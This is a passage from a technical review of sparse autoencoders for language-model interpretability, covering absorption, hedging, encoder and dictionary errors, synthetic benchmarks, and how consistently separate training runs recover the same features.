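Hedging comes from the reconstruction term of the loss, while absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found absorption in SAEs with enough latents for every feature. Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which a child feature is active only when its parent is. For example, a feature for the word "short" is active only when the feature for "starts with S" is.

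With correct atoms, the word "short" needs two latents, one for the parent feature and one for the child. The L1 penalty favours a single atom that points along the sum of the two features, as it does when two features are always active together. If both features have size 1, this atom keeps the reconstruction exact, but it is 45 degrees away from the child feature. The parent's latent must then stay off whenever the child is active.

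Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active in 25 percent of vectors and the other three in 5 percent each. When all four were independent, the SAE learned them perfectly. When one of the rarer features became a child of the common one, the parent's atom stayed correct, but its encoder kept the latent from firing whenever the child was active. The child's atom became a mixture of the two features.

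They found the same pattern in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2b. Its latent 6510 identifies words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. The atom for latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear classifier. If the "short" feature is perpendicular to that direction, this corresponds to a tilt of 7 degrees.

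This small component matters because latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 would. Its cosine with the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth as large, so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's atom, switching the latent off had no significant effect.

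They detected absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it.

| | Hedging in a narrow SAE | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Correlated features | A parent and child feature |
| Parent's encoder row | Gains part of the child | Gains a negative part of the child |
| Parent's atom | Tilts towards the child | Stays correct |
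| Child's atom | Does not exist | Tilts towards the parent |
| Gets worse with | Fewer latents | More latents |

Reducing either absorption or hedging can therefore increase the other. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring small groups of latents to reconstruct the data on their own, but each group then acts like a narrow SAE and shows hedging. Chanin and colleagues weighted the groups' losses so that the two effects nearly cancelled in a toy example with three equally common child features. When the child features had different frequencies, no single weight made the effects cancel for all of them.

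### Encoder errors and decoder errors

A latent's encoder row and atom are separate vectors, so one can be right while the other is wrong. Suppose the true atoms are perpendicular and the encoder row equals d* exactly, but the atom d has a cosine of 0.93 with d*. The latent fires on the right vectors with the right strength, but its reconstruction contains 0.37z of the wrong direction u. Adding this atom to the activations to strengthen the feature also adds u. If instead the atom is correct and the encoder row is tilted, the latent adds the right direction but fires on the wrong vectors.

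An encoder row can differ from its feature's atom without being wrong. If the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder row (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second. It therefore measures the first feature exactly, although it is 37 degrees away from that feature's atom. Using the atom itself as the row would give 0.6 for the second atom instead of 0.

With more atoms than dimensions, no set of encoder rows can cancel all the overlaps between atoms. Vafaii and colleagues prove a related limit for features that are either on or off, in data with Gaussian noise. If a feature's atom overlaps another without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the feature is active. An encoder that computes one weighted sum per feature can therefore make mistakes even with the true dictionary.

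Bal looked for the opposite case, in which the atom seems right but the latent never fires. He trained a small network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. He then trained a TopK SAE with 128 atoms on the network's activations. Each of the 22 features matched an atom with a cosine of at least 0.90. Two of them had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, but the matching latent did not fire on any of 500 vectors containing the feature.

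In both cases, the network stores two features in almost exactly opposite directions. The SAE learned one atom for each pair, and that atom's latent fires only for the feature on the positive side. Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine, so the atom also counted as a match for the other feature. A signed comparison would have given about −1 and rejected the match. Part of this result therefore comes from how he scored matches, but the SAE does lack a latent that detects the second feature. Pushing the activations in the atom's negative direction still strengthened that feature, as expected from the geometry.

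In a second SAE, which allowed 13 active latents instead of 4, three of the 18 matched features had latents that never fired for them. A fourth case appeared on a different computer system. Its latent had a cosine of 0.924 and was so close to the TopK cutoff that rounding differences decided whether it fired.

### Why rescaling cannot repair a direction

The L1 penalty also makes active latents too small, as in the Lasso. If the atom is correct and the true coefficient is 1, the SAE loss is (1 − ẑ)² + λẑ, which is smallest at ẑ = 1 − λ/2. For λ = 1, the latent is half as large as it should be. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists several activation functions and architectures proposed to counter this shrinkage, including JumpReLU.

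Multiplying the latent by a constant can correct its size but not the direction of its atom. Suppose z = 1 and shrinkage lowers every reading by 0.2. With a correct atom, the squared error is 0.04, and rescaling removes all of it. With a cosine of 0.93, the reading is 0.73 and the squared error is 0.175. The best rescaling lowers this error only to 0.135, which is the squared residual (z sin θ)². Rescaling also enlarges any false activations by the same factor.

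Rajamanoharan and colleagues propose a Gated SAE that determines which latents fire separately from how strongly they fire, and applies the penalty only to the first step. This removed the shrinkage. To test whether removing the shrinkage explained the Gated SAE's better performance, they took an ordinary SAE for a one-layer language model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This also removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap. They conclude that the Gated SAE performed better mainly because it had learned better directions.

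Bal obtained a seemingly different result. He froze the atoms and support of an L1-trained SAE, then chose new coefficients for each vector. The coefficients grew by 22.5 percent on average, and the mean squared error fell by 91.2 percent. For a TopK SAE, the average coefficient size shrank by only 0.05 percent, but the error still fell by 64.8 percent.

His test gives the coefficients much more freedom than one scale and offset per latent would. About four atoms are active in only eight dimensions, and their coefficients can be adjusted jointly for each vector, so they can compensate for wrong directions as well as shrinkage. The low error is therefore not evidence that the atoms are right. In L1-trained SAEs with this setting, only 77 percent of the well-represented features had an atom whose cosine with the feature was at least 0.90.

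## Sparse autoencoders tested against a known dictionary

On synthetic data the true dictionary is known, so researchers can test an SAE's one-pass encoder separately from the dictionary in its decoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this and concluded that an SAE's errors come mainly from the dictionary. Their main experiment supports this for most of the SAEs they trained, but it does not show why those dictionaries are poor. Encoder errors during training are one possible cause.

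### Data with held-out combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues choose random directions for the true atoms. Each data vector combines k of them, usually 10, with coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The data contain no noise. One standard setting has 100 atoms in 47 dimensions, just above the minimum of about 46 given by their rule, 2k ln(m/k), where m is the number of atoms.

Every feature appears in the training data, but some pairs of features never appear together. Whenever feature 1 is active in a training vector, the other nine active features come from the first half of the list. In the held-out test vectors, they come from the second half. A classifier then has to tell from the code whether the coefficient of feature 1 exceeds 0.5. If the code only tracks the features that usually accompany feature 1 in training, the classifier fails on the held-out vectors.

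Three measures describe the quality of a code:

- **Mean correlation coefficient.** Correlate each latent with each true feature across the test vectors, find the best one-to-one pairing, and average the absolute correlations of the pairs. A value of 1 means that every feature has a latent that tracks it perfectly, apart from a scale factor.
- **Support precision.** The share of active latents whose matched feature is truly active.
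- **Support recall.** The share of truly active features whose matched latent is active.

If 10 features are active and 20 latents fire, 8 of them correctly, precision is 0.4 and recall is 0.8. Low precision means that many of the latents that fire are wrong, and low recall means that many active features are missed.

### Replacing the encoder

After training each SAE, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze its decoder and computed new codes with FISTA, an accelerated version of the Lasso iteration that solves the problem afresh for every vector. They ran the same method with the true dictionary. They also tried classical dictionary learning, with FISTA as its coding step. For moderate numbers of features, the results were roughly:

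| Dictionary | Inference | Mean correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| Classical dictionary learning | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| SAE | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |

FISTA with the true dictionary kept a correlation of at least 0.83 on held-out combinations, even with 10,000 features, and the classifier was about 97 percent accurate. Better inference hardly helped with the SAE's dictionary. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code made no difference after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex problem.

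More training data did not bring the SAEs up to the level of classical dictionary learning either. With 100 features, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 vectors raised the correlation for classical dictionary learning from about 0.5 to 0.98. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 vectors, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from 0.45 to below 0.1.

The learned atoms had the right lengths but the wrong directions, so rescaling them did not improve the codes. With 100 features, classical dictionary learning reached an average cosine above 0.9 with the true atoms, while most SAEs stayed well below that. With 5,000 features, all the learned dictionaries had average cosines of about 0.2 to 0.35, or angles of about 70 degrees or more.

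The supports were correspondingly poor. With 5,000 features, 10 of them active, the SAEs produced these codes:

| SAE | Active latents | Support precision | Correct latents per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.009 | 1.1 |
| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.005 | 1.5 |
| TopK | about 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

TopK's precision fell from 0.49 with 100 features to 0.03 with 5,000, partly because the task is harder with more features. Choosing latents at random gives a precision of 0.1 with 100 features and 0.002 with 5,000. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did no better than chance with 100 features, because they activated about 90 percent of their latents. Refitting the coefficients by least squares on the SAE's support made the codes worse, which confirms that the support itself was wrong.

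### Too few vectors for 5,000 atoms

Classical dictionary learning also failed at 5,000 features, so the SAEs' failure there is weak evidence about SAEs in particular. A shortage of data may explain both failures. The runs that varied the number of features used 5,000 training vectors, so with 5,000 features, each feature was active in only about 10 vectors.

A dictionary with 5,000 atoms can store each of the 5,000 training vectors as its own atom, so that every vector has an exact code with one active atom. If the true atoms have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, that atom's coefficient is about 1.8, while the coefficients of the true code add up to about 5. The memorised dictionary therefore has a lower Lasso objective than the true one, and even a perfect optimiser would not return the true dictionary. With 100 features, memorising the data is impossible and each feature appears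 about 500 times, so the smaller experiments are more informative.

### Where the frozen-decoder results conflict

TopK does not fit the conclusion at 100 features. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true atoms, and FISTA with TopK's frozen dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on held-out combinations. TopK's own encoder levelled off at 0.45 or less in the test with more data, and about half the latents it activated were wrong. Here the encoder seems to be weaker than the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues mention TopK's frozen dictionary as an exception.

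They also give conflicting accounts of two results. In the text, TopK's high cosine similarities disappear as the number of features grows, but in a figure caption they stay above 0.9 at every size. They describe the gain from replacing the encoder as negligible in the main text, but report in an appendix that the replacement consistently improves on the SAEs, most of all on held-out combinations.

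The choice of λ explains some of the uncertainty about the gain. The main experiment used λ = 0.1 for FISTA, but when Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 2, the frozen dictionaries mostly did best near 0.5. For some SAEs with 5,000 features, this raised the correlation to about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the SAE's own encoder and the 0.95 possible with the true dictionary.

A bigger doubt is that the sparsity penalty during training had a weight of only 0.0001, a thousand times smaller than the λ used for FISTA. This probably explains why the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated nearly all their latents. When codes need not be sparse, many different sets of 100 atoms can reproduce 47-dimensional data equally well, so the training objective barely favours the true set. Changing λ after training cannot fix this, but a stronger penalty during training might have produced better dictionaries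 with the same encoders.

### What one-pass encoding costs

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that an encoder with one weighted sum per feature cannot recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, even where the sparse code is unique. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones.

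Three atoms in the plane, 120 degrees apart, show why. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866), with non-negative coefficients and at most two active features. The encoder row (1, 0.577), followed by a ReLU, gives the right coefficient for feature 1 when features 1 and 2 are active, and zero, also correct, when features 2 and 3 are active. But when features 1 and 3 are active, it gives the coefficient of feature 1 minus that of feature 3, or zero if feature 3 is stronger, so it misses feature 1 completely when both coefficients are 1. No single row works for all three pairs, while basis pursuit with non-negative codes recovers each of them.

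If the training data never contain features 1 and 3 together, the row looks perfect until someone tests it on that pair. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a similar failure with three features in two dimensions. When they added a layer of 256 units to the encoder, it recovered the combinations from training almost perfectly, but it still represented the held-out combination with pairs of features that had appeared together in training.

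*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* also measures the amortisation gap on synthetic eight-dimensional data with 16 features, three of them active. When the true dictionary was supplied, optimising the code for each vector gave the highest correlation with the true codes. An encoder with a hidden layer also beat the SAE's encoder, by nearly 10 percent.

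When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, optimising the codes afterwards no longer gave the SAE a clear advantage, which agrees with the frozen-decoder experiment. Classical sparse coding, which optimises the codes throughout training, did more than 10 percent better. The network with the hidden layer also learned a dictionary about 10 percent closer to the true one than the SAE's, although both have the same kind of linear decoder. Better inference during training therefore seems to have improved the dictionary.

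The frozen-decoder experiment cannot detect this effect because it replaces the encoder only after training. Another experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues comes closer to detecting it. They started classical dictionary learning from the TopK SAE's dictionary for 100 features, with FISTA supplying the codes for every further update. The correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds, while a random starting dictionary needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

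### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test, with data meant to look more like a language model's activations. Its synthetic model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The most common feature is active in 40 percent of vectors and the rarest in 0.05 percent. About two-thirds of the features belong to parent-child hierarchies, and at most one child of each parent can be active. The features also have weak random correlations.

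They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. They measure how well a latent detects its feature with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. None of the SAEs they trained on 200 million vectors scored above about 0.88. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

A supervised linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Like a one-pass encoder, such a classifier computes a single weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, so the encoder's form reduces performance only slightly on these data. Most of the SAEs' shortfall must come from what they learn. The encoder's form probably reduces performance more in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' 47-dimensional setting, where a typical atom has an overlap of nearly 0.4 with its closest neighbour, compared with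 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

More elaborate inference does not guarantee better features. Matching pursuit SAEs, whose encoder works much like OMP without the refitting, had the lowest reconstruction error with 4,096 latents, but their atoms and F1 scores were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved while the learned features got worse. They conclude that this encoder exploits accidental overlaps between atoms to fit the data.

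Researchers can also use known features to check other tests of SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench to deliberately damaged SAEs and to a perfect SAE built from the true atoms and codes.

### Better inference during training

Vafaii and colleagues used SynthSAEBench to test BeFOND, a method with no encoder. BeFOND treats each feature as on or off and repeatedly updates the probability that it is on. This probability falls when other features with overlapping atoms already account for the same part of the vector, an effect known as explaining away.

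BeFOND also rescales the dictionary update to cancel the effect of how often each feature is active. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature that is active in few vectors contributes little to the average gradient, so its atom improves slowly. For the range of frequencies in SynthSAEBench, the slowest direction takes at least 800 times as long as the fastest to make the same relative progress. Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, reduces this ratio, but in a simplified analysis it remains at least 28. Vafaii and colleagues prove that with BeFOND's rescaling, all atoms improve at the same rate if the codes stay fixed and their statistics match the model's.

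They gave every method 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. For three kinds of SAE, they also tried improved training recipes that kept more latents in use, lowered the learning rate towards the end and adjusted the sparsity. The table shows results for the standard recipe before the arrow and the improved one after it. The cosine here is the average over matched pairs of learned and true atoms, so it measures only the dictionary.

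| Method | Average cosine | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 → 0.81 | 0.45 → 0.68 | 0.30 → 0.59 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 → 0.86 | 0.33 → 0.85 | 0.19 → 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 → 0.84 | 0.55 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.85 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

BeFOND did best on every measure, but the improved recipes closed most of the gap in the cosines. Under the standard recipe, about half of the JumpReLU SAE's latents never fired, and their atoms were useless. Under the improved recipe, the same kind of one-pass encoder learned a dictionary with an average cosine of 0.86, so one-pass inference during training does not necessarily produce a poor dictionary. Each improved recipe was run only once.

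Two ablations separate the effects of inference and learning. In the first, Vafaii and colleagues removed the suppressive interactions between features from BeFOND's inference, using 4,096 latents and data compressed into 256 dimensions. The average cosine was 0.28 without the interactions and 0.69 with them. The cosine depends only on the dictionary, so the difference must have arisen during training. This is the most direct evidence that poor inference produces a poor dictionary, although it comes from a single run of each version. The ablation also overstates the effect for SAEs, whose encoders can learn rows that partly cancel the overlaps; a JumpReLU SAE reached 0.56 on the same task.

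The second ablation kept BeFOND's kind of inference but updated the dictionary by ordinary gradient descent. After 100,000 updates, its dictionary was worse than the full method's dictionary after 1,000, which had an average cosine of 0.50. Good inference is therefore not enough if rare features are learned too slowly. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so other settings also differed.

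The improvement is expensive. In their current implementation, BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK SAE.

### How realistic the features are

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' features are probably much simpler than a language model's. Apart from the held-out combinations, they occur independently and about equally often, and exactly k are active in every vector. The SAE also has one latent per feature. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* mostly uses similar data and lists constant sparsity and uncorrelated features among its limitations. These simplifications remove the main causes of hedging and absorption, so SAEs could do worse on real activations for reasons that such tests cannot reveal.

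In other respects, the test may be harder than finding features in a real model. It has barely enough dimensions for the number of active features, and many coefficients are close to zero. The same rule gives a minimum of about 420 dimensions for SynthSAEBench, which has 768. An SAE that fails in 47 dimensions might therefore still find many features in a language model.

SynthSAEBench includes unequal frequencies, hierarchies and correlations, but nobody knows how strong these should be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the overlap between atoms to match that of a billion random directions in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, whose number of features is unknown. The benchmark's directions are also random, so the atoms for "dog" and "wolf" would be no more alike than those for "dog" and "Tuesday". In a real model, related features may have similar directions, and some concepts may not correspond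 to a single direction.

The strengths of the features also favour BeFOND. An active feature in SynthSAEBench has an average coefficient between 4 and 5, with a standard deviation typically about a tenth of that. Vafaii and colleagues also switched off an option that makes a child feature's strength depend on its parent's. A method that treats features as on or off suits such data well. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary much more, the F1 scores of all their SAEs fell, because weak activations became hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

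## Sparse autoencoders on language models, where the true dictionary is unknown

The true atoms behind a language model's activations are unknown, so nobody can compute the dictionary error E. Researchers gather indirect evidence about it by training the same SAE several times and comparing the results, or by testing whether its latents help to detect and edit concepts.

### What two runs imply about the error

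Two training runs that differ only in the random seed usually give different dictionaries. Suppose two matched atoms, one from each run, differ by an angle φ and lie at angles θ₁ and θ₂ from the true atom d*. By the triangle inequality for angles, θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ φ, so the larger error is at least φ/2. If the matched atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.7, then φ is 45.6 degrees, and at least one of them is off by about 23 degrees or more, whatever the true direction is.

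The errors are this small only if d* lies exactly midway between the two atoms. To see what happens otherwise, suppose both atoms are off by the same angle θ, and let ρ be the inner product of the two error directions. Then

cos φ = cos² θ + ρ sin² θ

| Cosine between runs | Error θ if ρ = −1 (opposite) | Error θ if ρ = 0 (unrelated) | Error θ if ρ = 0.5 (similar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9° | 13° | 18° |
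| 0.8 | 18° | 27° | 39° |
| 0.7 | 23° | 33° | 51° |

Unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so the middle column is the natural estimate for runs with independent errors. If ρ = 1, the cosine between the runs is 1 for every θ, so both runs learn the same direction even when it is wrong.

### How much runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. All runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two runs twice, once by encoder rows and once by atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared only 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the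 larger Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared.

Among nine SAE training runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one run. Some of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its counterpart in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and an unrelated description. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed this feature.

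Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much better agreement is possible. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on a different part of Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of 0.80 between matched atoms. The two results are less contradictory than they look. Song and colleagues averaged the cosines of the atoms alone, used half as many latents, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Their average also hides large differences between common and rare features:

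| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Only the 33 most active latents have an average cosine that would allow errors below 10 degrees in both runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each atom of one run had a counterpart in the others with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, an atom had a counterpart in about 75 percent of the other runs, but many atoms reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them harmed the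 reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

Feature stability also depends on the number of active latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64 percent of features were stable with 64 active latents, 56 percent with 128, and almost none with 256. A predictor using six statistics from a single run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 percent of the time, so a user can flag features that are probably unstable without training a second SAE.

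Even similar dictionaries can produce different supports. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents on Pythia-160M, using different seeds. Matched atoms from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but for the same activation vector, only 40% of the latents active in at least one run were active in both. The two runs therefore shared about 23 of their 40 active latents, and the other 17 in each depended on the seed.

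### Errors that every run shares

Agreement between runs with different seeds does not prove that a dictionary is correct, because training can produce the same error in every run. Hedging, for example, tilts an atom towards a correlated feature, and changing the seed does not remove the correlation because it comes from the data.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy when training combines reconstruction error with an L1 penalty on non-negative codes. One condition is that no latent fires only while another is active. Suppose a network has one feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as characters, and another for digits within such text. The optimal dictionary cannot give each feature its own latent, because the digit latent would fire only when the base64 latent did. Instead, it splits the general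 feature into narrower ones, such as digits in base64 and letters in base64. All runs that reach the optimum share this distortion, even though the network has the general feature.

Choosing the number of active latents only by how well runs agree is risky for the same reason. Runs agreed better with 64 active latents than with 256, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active latents make atoms absorb parts of correlated features. Agreement still gives some guidance, because Song and colleagues report that it also falls when the codes are too sparse.

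Disagreement between runs can also overstate the error in the learned dictionary. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 synthetic features, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true atoms but 0.77 between runs. The average with the true atoms covers the 80 best-matching latents, while the average between runs covers all 160, so the spare latents probably explain much of the gap. With 80 latents for 800 features, the average was 0.75 with the true atoms and 0.60 between runs. If the errors in different runs were unrelated, the average between runs would be about 0.75², or 0.56.

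### Detecting and editing concepts

Another way to judge a dictionary is by how useful its codes are. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight text datasets, with labels such as professions, product categories and programming languages. The classifiers received the codes from dictionary learning with FISTA, the codes from an SAE, or the raw activations. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

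| Input to the classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning with FISTA | 95.79 | 92.38 |
| SAE | 94.63 | 92.21 |
| Raw activations | 95.62 | 92.21 |

On Gemma-2-2B, dictionary learning beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 points, and made about a fifth fewer errors. It beat the raw activations on six of the eight, but its average lead was only 0.17 points. On Pythia-70M, all three inputs were within 0.2 points of one another.

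This ranking fits the synthetic experiments but is weak evidence about individual atoms. The classifier takes every latent as input, so it can combine several wrong atoms into a correct answer, and the raw activations do almost as well without any dictionary. The comparison also changes the dictionary and the inference method together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts, so they could not repeat their test on new combinations.

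Vafaii and colleagues used two stricter tests on Gemma-2-2B. In the first, the classifier receives only one latent, selected for each of 113 tasks, so other latents cannot compensate for a bad one. The second, a benchmark called RAVEL, tests selective editing. For example, an edit to the latents for "Rome" might aim to make the model place the city in Egypt without changing the language it gives for the inhabitants. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of other facts. With 524,288 latents, the results were:

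| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy with one latent | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Matryoshka or BatchTopK SAE, whichever was better | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope, a public JumpReLU SAE | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Mean-field inference with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND also gained more from extra width. When the number of latents increased from 16,384 to 524,288, the accuracy of a classifier using one latent rose by 1.8 points for BeFOND, compared with about 0.6 for the two newly trained SAEs. The differences between methods were smaller when the classifier could use five latents.

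Iterative inference is not enough by itself. The method in the last row of the table also optimises the code separately for each vector, but it updates the dictionary with Adam, and it did worse than the one-pass SAEs on both tests. Vafaii and colleagues describe earlier results with iterative inference on language models as mixed.

Nelson and colleagues also obtained mixed results. They replaced the one-pass encoder with a five-step encoder modelled on iterative thresholding and trained it together with the dictionary. On synthetic data with independent random atoms, two runs had almost identical supports. On Pythia-160M, the new encoder lowered the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between supports fell from 0.53 to 0.38 and the average cosine between dictionaries from 0.86 to 0.80. They suspect that the optimisation caused these drops. Using better inference (OMP)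 on the trained dictionaries of their TopK SAEs did not help either, as the supports of two runs overlapped by 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the SAEs' own encoders.

### Dictionaries with random directions

A high score is evidence of a correct dictionary only if a wrong dictionary would score lower. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B with SAEs of 73,728 latents. In one control, the atoms stayed fixed at random directions while the encoder learned. In a second, the atoms could move, but only within 37 degrees of their random starting directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

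Keeping the atoms completely fixed clearly worsened two measures. The share of variance that a JumpReLU SAE explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the RAVEL score of a BatchTopK SAE fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But with 225 active latents, classification from a single latent scored 0.70 for both fixed and trained atoms. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

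The atoms that could move by up to 37 degrees did nearly as well as trained ones on every measure. They explained 0.79 of the variance and scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. Their interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. To compute this score, one language model describes a latent using passages that activate it, and a second uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent.

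These atoms can be much closer to a feature than random directions are. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature, but turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.6. If the starting directions are uniformly random, the closest of the 73,728 atoms can reach about 0.67 after the same turn. That atom is still 48 degrees from the feature, so either the scores hardly depend on errors this large or the trained atoms are not much closer to the true features. In both cases, a good score is little evidence that the atoms are correct.

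The interpretability score is also limited because it tests when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, rather than the direction of its atom. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that a network does not necessarily use a feature that has a good description.

Even on synthetic data, where the true dictionary is known, reconstruction can be a misleading measure of whether an SAE has recovered it. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on synthetic data with 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions. Three of the types explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost no features. For one of these, the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 true atoms had a learned counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the atoms.

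The controls can also be compared with the RAVEL results of Vafaii and colleagues, though only roughly, because the widths and training data differ. On the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, the atoms confined to 37 degrees scored up to 0.78 with 320 active latents, above the Gemma Scope SAE's 0.756 and below BeFOND's 0.827. A lead over ordinary SAEs would be more convincing if the same method scored clearly lower with its atoms held near random directions.

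Comparing atoms between runs should identify such atoms more reliably. Suppose two runs start from different random directions, and an atom in each moves as far as it can towards the same feature. If the remaining components of the two atoms are unrelated, their cosine is at most about 0.67², or 0.45. Song and colleagues' average of 0.80 is well above that, although it comes from a smaller model and a narrower SAE. Paulo and Belrose's unshared latents could include many atoms that never moved far from their starting points.

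### If no true dictionary exists

The half-angle argument assumes that a true atom exists for each pair of learned atoms to approximate. Paulo and Belrose doubt that SAEs uncover a universal set of features. They regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, and other runs may divide them differently.

The unstable atoms that Gerasimov and colleagues found are partly consistent with this view. The individual atoms did not reappear across runs, but together they spanned similar subspaces. If a network represents some quantity as a point in a plane, many pairs of atoms describe that plane equally well, and none of them is the true pair. However, the unstable atoms effectively used about 60 percent of all dimensions, so knowing their common subspace narrows down the individual atoms very little.

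Dorrell shows that the optimal dictionary divides concepts more finely as it widens, until every data vector's direction has its own atom. The training objective therefore does not identify one width as correct. A researcher who finds "base64" with a narrow SAE and "digits in base64" with a wide one cannot tell from the dictionaries alone which of the two the network uses.

Even a known dictionary can leave the code ambiguous. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, an accurate encoder is never unique. If a continuous encoder produces k-sparse codes with a given accuracy and uses every atom, another encoder is equally accurate but chooses different supports on some of the data. The three atoms in the plane from the first example show how this can happen, since d₂ + d₃ and d₁ + 2d₃ are the same vector. Agreement on the atoms therefore does not guarantee agreement on the support.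 The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, so it does not rule out true features in a language model.

They also give conditions under which two runs must nearly agree on both. The atoms in any two observed supports must together satisfy a restricted isometry condition, the atoms must occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the reconstruction error must be small. The disagreement vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. In their Pythia experiments, the error was still about 15 to 18 percent of the activations' squared length.

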